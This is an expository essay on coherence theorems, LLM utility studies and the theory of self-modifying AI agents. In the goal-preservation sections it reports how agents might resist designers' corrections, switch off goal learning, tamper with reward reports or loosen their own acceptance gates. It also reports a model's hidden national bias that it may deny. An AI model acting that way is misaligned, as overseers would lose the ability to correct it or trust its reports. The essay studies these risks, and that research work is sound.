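In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that systems able to improve themselves will represent their goals as utility functions and come close to rational economic behaviour. He expected this of sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracted it. The transcript of a talk he gave that year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes the mechanism. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection punish such weaknesses, but only the ones that a competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can examine its own structure could look for every possible weakness in advance, and it would have a reason to remove each one if the repair was cheap enough. The limit of this process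 is an agent that maximises expected utility. (Omohundro added that such an agent would protect its utility function from change, which is a separate argument.)

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales breaks this kind of argument into three premises, all of which critics have disputed. The first is that an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such trades. The third is that knowing that an AI acts like a maximiser helps people predict what it will do.

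### Preferences with gaps

Thornley checked the theorems cited for the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and two later ones like it don't mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments do, but they show only that an agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, and they don't limit what the agent prefers. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy.

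Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose a collector has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the collector were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. A collector who still has no preference has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Machines built from heuristics could easily have such gaps. A robot with one rule about minutes of delay and another about dented shelves, and no way to convert between them, has no reason to rank a late parcel against a small dent.

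A money pump can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a collector starts with an egg and a dollar and swaps them for an album, which is permissible because the collector prefers neither option. The collector then swaps the album for the egg without the dollar, which is permissible for the same reason, and ends up with the egg but one dollar less.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the collector, who has given up the egg and the dollar, refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that following the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. An agent that follows the rule avoids every money pump of this type without filling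 in the gaps in its preferences.

The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. A collector who started with the album might trade it for the egg alone, while one who gave up the egg and the dollar to get the album would not. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits both trades. Trading the egg and the dollar for the album implies that the album has at least as much utility as the two together, and trading the album for the egg implies that the egg has at least as much utility as the album. The egg alone would then have at least as much utility as the egg with a dollar, but the collector prefers the egg with a dollar.

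In the comments on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a short theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and nobody can exploit it with a money pump, its strict preferences cannot form a cycle. Shah noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that avoiding cycles is a weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption.

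Bales points out a different problem with the first premise, which is that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.01% chance. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, so it has no guaranteed loss, even though its choices look strange.

### Whether consistency is worth the effort

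Even if every violation did allow a guaranteed loss, a capable system might tolerate some violations. Bales gives the example of company boards, where majority votes among three directors can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, the same cycle that the robot's three counts produced among the docks. Boards face fierce competition and still vote this way, presumably because hardly anybody manages to exploit it or because voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

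To exploit an AI's inconsistent preferences, someone has to know about them, want to use them and have the right things to trade. A person determined to take advantage of an AI can instead use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Keeping its preferences consistent also takes effort that the AI could put into something else, such as learning to recognise fraud. No machine can do enough computation to act exactly like a maximiser in every possible situation, unless it describes the world very coarsely.

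Bales adds an objection that applies directly to self-modification. If the dock robot designs its own successor, it could remove the circle from the successor's preferences by making it prefer A to C. The successor would then spend charge to move from C to A, which the present robot considers a change for the worse because it prefers C to A. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often the robot expects to go all the way round the circle.

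Bales thinks weaker versions of the argument are more plausible. For example, advanced AI might approximate a maximiser, or act like one only in the situations it is most likely to meet. This seems right for the dock robot, whose engineers would fix its circular preferences after the first flat battery but might never discover an inconsistency that does no harm in practice.

### Self-modifying agents that do not become maximisers

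The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described agents that try to keep expected utility within a range instead of making it as high as possible. These agents would be willing to modify themselves but would have no reason to become maximisers. The idea is appealing because the most extreme plans are the most likely to have dangerous side effects.

In Armstrong's example, three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one action, and the agent must decide beforehand which of the other two it would choose in each case.

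| Policy | Left with 0 and 5 | Left with 5 and 10 | Left with 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Always take the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Circular policy | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Reverse circular policy | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The circular policy takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. It and its reverse are the only fixed policies that land in the range. Changing any single choice in either moves the average by at least 1.67, which is too much, and every transitive policy differs from one of them by a single choice. (Choosing at random also averages 5.)

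With these numbers, the agent doesn't need to commit in advance. It could wait to see which action disappears, then take 5 if it is still available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. If the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, waiting is risky because the agent might be left with 0 and 4, and no mixture of those exceeds 4. It would then want to rewrite itself in advance to follow a circular policy or to choose at random. This self-modification would make the agent less consistent, contrary to Omohundro's prediction.

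Agents that aim for a range of average utility violate the independence axiom. They prefer a certain 5 to a certain 0, but if each is mixed half and half with a 10, the averages become 7.5 and 5 and the preference reverses. Armstrong admitted that the design is flawed because an agent could reach its range by mixing an extreme plan with a deliberately useless one. A satisficer can also turn itself into a maximiser without breaking its rule, because the best possible plan is always good enough for it. Armstrong's example refutes the claim that every self-modifying agent becomes a maximiser, but it gives little indication of how often engineers will build the exceptions.

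### A utility function for any behaviour

Bales's third premise, that the maximiser description helps with prediction, depends on what the utility function covers. If it can cover whole histories, including the agent's own actions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, one such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to the rest. The dock robot maximises a function of this kind when it drives in circles. Shah has made the same point with a robot that only twitches.

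A utility function can predict a system's behaviour if utility depends only on certain results, such as minutes taken and parcels delivered. For example, if a robot takes a long route to save time because the short aisle is blocked, it should switch when the aisle clears. But no theorem guarantees that a capable agent's behaviour will fit such a restricted function. Money-pump arguments need the same restriction, because somebody who drives from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back may like driving rather than have circular preferences.

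An agent can also have a consistent utility function that gives it no reason to seek power. For example, an agent could get a utility of 1 for copying a skilled trader's legal trades and for doing nothing whenever the trader would break the law, and 0 otherwise. It would maximise expected utility without having any reason to seize more money. Chess programs play far better than people while considering only legal moves, and none of them tampers with its opponent's computer to win. Predicting that a system will seek power requires knowing what it values and which actions it considers, neither of which can be inferred from its consistency alone.

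### Why some still expect coherence to grow

Yudkowsky, one of the main defenders of these arguments, compared the theorems to spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. He thinks that anyone who works through enough examples will see that plans without waste have the form of utility maximisation. After Thornley's criticism, Yudkowsky's followers can no longer claim that the theorems prove this, but they can still say that no rival theory has comparable support.

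*Why not subagents*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, replies more specifically to Thornley, arguing that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make agreements with themselves that complete those preferences. The robot is like a committee of two, one member caring about minutes and the other about dents, each with a veto. Suppose an opportunity will come up that will either help the first member by 10 and harm the second by 1, or do the reverse, with equal probability. With vetoes, the robot always declines and both members gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept in either case, which amounts to fixing an exchange rate between minutes and dents, each can expect to gain 4.5.

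Thornley answered that the post covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which the agent vetoes trades one at a time. An agent that compares whole plans would also see that "accept either" is better than "decline both" for each of its aims, and could choose it without adopting an exchange rate for every other decision. Still, the post is right that leaving trade-offs unsettled has a real drawback, which grows with the number of opportunities that help one aim but harm another.

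Shah thinks coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. The argument must also show that AI systems will have goals, and he thinks there are plausible reasons to expect this. Training is a likely source of goals, because scoring results is usually easier than judging each action. A trading firm, for example, learns its profits daily but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. A system trained on results may therefore come to pursue them, which would make it the more predictable kind of maximiser.

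Commercial demand also favours consistency, because AI companies want systems that can complete long projects, and a system that keeps undoing its own work cannot finish them. One commenter argued that solving new problems requires staying consistent across long chains of reasoning, so training a system to solve them will also make it consistent. This is the strongest of the replies, since it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the system. However, it only supports consistency within a project, and a system could have that in every project without pursuing a single goal across all of them.

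### Utility functions fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistent language models' choices are. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

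They then fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The model's chance of choosing *x* over *y* depends on the distance *d* between their averages, measured against the randomness in both:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \text{chance of choosing } x = \Phi(d)$$

Φ converts *d*, a distance in standard deviations, into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has an average utility of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, then *d* is 1 and the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

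The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of all triples circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, were closer to the averages that expected-utility theory requires. A simple probe could read the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

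The researchers tested the utility functions on held-out choices and limited them to described outcomes, so the fit is informative, unlike the one that exists for a twitching robot. It also revealed preferences that direct questions might miss. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

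It is harder to say whether the preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated the models' decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley's collector would also have to pick an option if forced to answer "A" or "B". To find a gap in the preferences, an experimenter has to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. Models that always answer "A" complicate this further, because they look indifferent when their answers are averaged over both orders of the options.

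The results also do not point to Omohundro's mechanism, since no model in the study had rewritten itself to avoid losses. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, the consistency may come largely from the human-written text in that data.

Two studies tested whether such utilities affect what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. They conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never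 less than 88.9%. But behavioural experiments using the resulting rankings reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

Stated choices can also fail a stricter test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms with prices attached. If a model's answers come from one function measured in dollars, different kinds of question about the same room should imply the same value, but the paper reports that they did not. A model's answers may therefore rank outcomes consistently without giving a stable measure of how much better one outcome is than another, which expected utility depends on.

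### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether a model that does something unintended is steadily pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving erratically. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into bias and variance, much as statisticians do for prediction methods. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

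$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a trip takes 14 minutes. A model that always predicts 10 has an error-incoherence of 0, because it makes the same mistake every time. A model that predicts 10 half the time and 20 the other half averages 15, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 25 and its error-incoherence is 25/26, or about 96%.

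Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. All of these models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them. On every type of task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more erratic.

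The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues tried to create a mesa-optimiser by training small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

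When several o4-mini answers were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the trip example, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 25 to 6.25 and the error-incoherence from 96% to 86%. But averaging can't help a robot that has already hit a shelf. Allowing models to reason for longer also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not always make errors more erratic.

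Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The exception is a system trained on a badly chosen objective, where they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

The forum user RobertM disputed much of this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). The measure is a proportion, so a system that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent if its few failures are random, while a rock scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also disagreed with the paper's reading of the results on size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The bias of the small imitation networks came from lack of ability, which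 has little to do with pursuing the wrong goal.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that errors become more erratic as attempts get longer. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions rather than the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies. The link between length and erratic errors is still the hot mess paper's best-supported result, and its claims about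 larger models are much weaker.

### How both findings can be right

Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in larger models, and Hägele and colleagues found erratic failures that greater size doesn't reliably fix. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study averages out the randomness that the second measures. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 84% of the time. Under Mazeika and colleagues' method, this fits a utility function exactly. But suppose *x* is the correct answer to a test question, and score *x* as 1 and *y* as 0. The squared bias is 0.16², or about 0.026, and the variance is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is 84%.

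The tasks also differ in length. A system can choose between two outcomes by answering with a single letter, but repairing software takes many steps, and a system with a fixed ranking of outcomes can still make mistakes along the way. If it has a 1% chance of error at each step and never corrects its errors, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, the chance of leaving at least one uncorrected falls to about 10%, even though its preferences haven't changed.

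The two studies disagree about future systems. Mazeika and colleagues expect models to act increasingly on their utilities, while Hägele and colleagues expect failures that serve no stable goal. The gap between stated preferences and behaviour in the seven newer models counts against Mazeika and colleagues' forecast. Hägele and colleagues' forecast could fail if companies train models to catch their own mistakes, which they have good reason to do. A system that could modify itself would have the same reason, and it might gain more from catching its mistakes than from removing a circular preference that nobody exploits.

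## Self-modification in agents that maximise expected utility

An explicit maximiser that can rewrite its own code can treat each possible rewrite as one more action. It predicts what would happen with and without the change, and makes the change only if doing so gives higher expected utility. This condition for keeping a change is its acceptance rule. The decision depends on whether the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function or the one it would have after the change, and on how well it predicts its own later behaviour.

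### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose an engineer offers the warehouse robot a patch that would make it score trips by battery charge instead of minutes. The robot now averages 12 minutes a trip, and it predicts that with the patch it would choose a slower route that saves charge and would average 20. It decides before installing the patch, so it scores the two futures by minutes, as −12 and −20, and refuses. With the patch installed it would rate the slow route higher, but it doesn't use that rating to decide.

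Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to keep its goal through every change it makes to itself, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. This is called goal preservation. The agent can still change everything else about itself. For example, a robot that plans routes would accept a patch that made its route search faster.

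The argument has exceptions. Suppose the managers will fit a faster motor if the robot accepts the battery goal, and with that motor even the charge-saving route takes 9 minutes. The robot accepts because −9 is better than −12 by its present goal, and afterwards it has no reason to change back. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes another case, in which an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

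### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. It can change either one in any way at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model if one fixed rule determines how experience changes the agent's behaviour.

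They compare three ways of calculating the value of an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here u<sub>t</sub> and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u<sub>t+1</sub> and π<sub>t+1</sub> are the ones it will have after the change. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and γ is the discount factor.

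Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program. Its utility function is the reward it receives for winning. It discovers a bug: a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose it plans for its next ten games, a win is worth 1, and it expects to win eight games with its present function. With the new function, all moves would be equally good, so it would play at random and win none.

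| Agent | Scores future games with | Expects moves to come from | Keep the function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have by then | either policy | 8 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 8 | 8 | could do either |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have by then | 8 | 0 | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function and stops trying to win. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving, to prevent anyone from restoring the original function. Everitt and colleagues say it might equally not mind being shut down, and they leave open what would determine which happens. The ignorant agent does not want to change its utility function, but it fails to see that doing so would affect its play. It might therefore replace the function by accident, much as a Mars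 rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function because it predicts that changing it would lose ten games, and it counts those games as losses. The proof that this always works considers one change at a time. If a new policy would play worse in some position the agent might reach, the agent foresees this and scores adopting the policy lower than keeping its present one. Any policy it does adopt must therefore play as well as the original, and the same reasoning applies to the next change. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as a rewrite that plays the same moves faster. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

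"Harmless" means harmless according to the original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal from people over time, it will have an incentive to switch the learning off, because adopting a different goal later would make it do worse by its current one. For the same reason, it may remove any routine that makes it try unpromising actions to gain information. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, which would leave the utility function unchanged but feed it false results.

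The theorem also assumes that the world responds to what the agent does, not to its code. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a puzzle in which this assumption fails. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that would pay averages (100 − 10) / 2 = $45, and one that would refuse averages nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that maximises expected money given what it now knows will refuse. If it thinks about this before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. The rewrite preserves its goal of making money but changes how it makes decisions. An observer who relied on goal preservation to predict the agent's behaviour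 would therefore get its goal right but wrongly expect it to refuse.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine with a very strict acceptance rule, under which it changes nothing until it has proved that the change will help. He described it in 2003 in *Gödel Machines*, naming it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which need not be a good one. It also has a utility function, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms (statements it takes as given) that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its surroundings.
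2. While the program works on the task, the searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite will raise expected utility.
3. As soon as the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine carries out that rewrite, which can alter any part of its code.
4. The new version continues with the task, using whatever searcher the rewrite has left it.

Schmidhuber adds in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. The machine would do this only after proving it worthwhile, for instance because the search was using computing time that the task needed.

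Schmidhuber claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement when it should have waited for a large one. The proof has to show that rewriting now is better than leaving the present code running, and the present code would go on looking for other rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would save one minute a trip but delete the searcher, and the searcher would probably find a way to save three minutes by tomorrow. The machine couldn't prove that the first rewrite was worthwhile, so it would keep searching. In Everitt and colleagues' terms the machine is realistic, since it has to predict what the new code will do and score that with its present utility function.

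Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work, and the obvious explanation is that it has to prove so much. It needs axioms about its surroundings that are true and detailed enough to support a proof. For the warehouse, they would have to cover pallets, worn wheels and staff habits. A proof that relies on a false axiom guarantees nothing.

Searching for proofs is also extremely slow. Checking every sequence of a dozen steps can take years, and a proof about a whole program might run to thousands of steps. Schmidhuber's searcher is efficient in the sense that it slows the work by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all", but it would have to find that proof with the slow searcher.

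Many good changes have no proof that they will help. If engineers retrain the network that recognises pallets, they know it has improved because it makes fewer mistakes on new photographs, even though no theorem guaranteed the improvement. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite available, "then humans will not find one either". That may be true of rewrites with proofs, but engineers make most of their improvements without one. Later self-modifying systems have mostly replaced proof with testing.

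### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof would have trouble trusting its successor, even with unlimited computing power and true axioms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which then approve more of the same kind. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes such an agent as tiling itself, like identical tiles repeated across a floor.

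The problem arises as follows:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it has proved, in some proof system T, that the action is safe.
2. A wants to build a faster agent, B, which will follow the same rule and use the same system T.
3. A cannot check B's actions one by one, because B will work out things that A hasn't. (If A could predict everything B would do, it would have little reason to build B.)
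4. A therefore needs a general argument: B acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever B does will be safe.
5. A accepts only proofs in T, so T itself would have to prove that whatever T proves is true. It can't.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

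The symbol ⊢ means "proves", φ is any statement, and □φ is the statement that T proves φ. The theorem means that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to T being consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem extends the result to every statement. If φ is "B's next action is safe", A can prove that T is reliable about that action only if A can already prove the action safe, which step 3 ruled out. If T did prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless.

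The general argument fails even when B is an exact copy of A. This makes the obstacle more serious than a lack of proofs for some safe changes, since an agent could do without those changes. Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to systems that look only for proofs up to a certain length.

The simplest of several partial repairs is for A to give B a weaker proof system that T can prove reliable. But B then has to give its own successor an even weaker one. If A starts with the strongest of 100 systems, each of which can prove only the weaker ones reliable, the line ends after 99 successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but regarded them as only a partial answer.

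Another approach is to give up certainty, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski and colleagues build on this observation. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when given the chance, and they sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One of these proofs doesn't require the agent to know what it will do later, but it makes other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew what that action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

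A third approach uses logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Everitt and colleagues wrote in their 2018 review that it avoids the obstacle for agents that reason about improved versions of themselves. Demski and colleagues also want to use it, but note that its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for choosing self-modifications. They expect even their next results to be "woefully unrealistic".

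The obstacle matters mainly to people who want a guarantee. A company that updates its robots' software tries the new version on a few robots first, without requiring the old version to produce a proof. But a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, which is why Yudkowsky and others wanted proofs.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes an agent that never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. They take an agent whose expected utility at the start is within a small amount ε of the best possible. It earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so with discount factor γ the most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ). They prove that its expected loss at step *t*, counting that step at full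 weight and discounting from there, is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. The agent is within ε of the best at step 1, so γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ can't exceed ε, and δ can't exceed ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The other limit applies because the agent can't lose more than all the utility available.

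Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, so the agent's expected utility is at most 100. The last column of the table is for an agent that optimises perfectly but whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step.

| Step | Worst-case loss, imperfect optimiser | Worst-case loss, slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 2 |
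| 700 | 11 | 2 |
| 900 | 84 | 2 |
| 918 | 100 | 2 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the bound. With these numbers, it acts correctly for 917 steps, earning 1 each time, then acts wrongly forever and earns nothing. At every step, it hands over to a successor that follows the same plan. Valued at step 1, the plan is almost optimal, because discounting reduces the rewards lost after step 917 to a total of about 0.01. Valued at step 918, it loses all 100. An agent that kept its original way of choosing, and stayed within 0.01 of the best each time it chose, would reconsider at step 918 and continue to act correctly. The self-modifying agent instead keeps following a plan it chose when the later steps counted for almost nothing.

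If people really care that little about the distant future, they have lost almost nothing. But designers often use a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then the loss is real. Heavier discounting makes the loss arrive sooner. With γ at 0.9, the ceiling is 10 and the bound reaches it at step 67.

Setting ε to zero makes the loss zero at every step, which gives back the earlier theorem about realistic agents. (Tětek and colleagues add that, strictly, it holds with probability one and not for every possible sequence of events.)

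The agent with the slightly wrong utility function does not get worse, because it optimises that function perfectly and never adopts a change that it would score lower. Its loss can still reach 2. Suppose one action is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. It may pick the worse one every time and lose 0.02 at each step, for a total loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2.

Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous in agents with imperfect knowledge than in agents that optimise imperfectly. This is true of how the loss grows over time, but not always of its size. If the agent's beliefs about what will happen next are off by up to 0.01, their formula gives a bound of 99.5 on the loss from the first step. In their example, the agent thinks that two actions each carry a 1% risk of ending all future utility, when one carries no risk and the other carries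 a 2% risk. If it always picks the risky one, it loses about two-thirds of the utility it could have gained, whether or not it can modify itself.

These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any step and that no human ever corrects it. If people instead restored the original program every 100 steps from a copy that the agent couldn't alter, and it was still within 0.01 of the best each time, the bound would never exceed about 0.03.

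### Changes that make later learning harder

A self-modification can raise an agent's utility now but leave it less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Like Gödel machines, the agents in their model make a change once they have proved that it raises utility. But the proof covers only the immediate gain, measured on the agent's limited evidence.

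Suppose the robot predicts whether an aisle will be blocked by fitting a curve to the time of day and predicting a blockage wherever the curve is above zero. A polynomial of degree *d* can switch between "clear" and "blocked" up to *d* times, so a straight line can switch only once. If the robot has logged ten trips at different times, a polynomial of degree nine can match the log exactly, even if the entries came from coin tosses. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the robot will be right tomorrow. Raising the degree never makes the match worse, so a robot that scores itself by how well it fits the log has no reason to stop raising it.

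Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which a set of prediction rules can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For the polynomials, it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues apply it to all the rules that an agent could reach through its own changes. Some fixed number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever the data are like, if and only if the VC dimension of that whole collection is finite.

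They propose an acceptance rule with two gates. The first tests the old and new versions on separate data and requires

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here ε<sub>V</sub> is how far a measured error rate might be from the true one, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. ε<sub>V</sub> is doubled because the test might underestimate the new version's error and overestimate the old one's at the same time. If ε<sub>V</sub> is three percentage points and τ is two, the measured error has to fall by at least eight points. The second gate requires the new version to stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension has a limit. The designers must choose that family before they see the test data.

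With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least τ. This limits how many changes the agent can make. If its error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

The guarantee holds only as long as the agent doesn't change the gates, and loosening them may raise its expected utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring any change to them to preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

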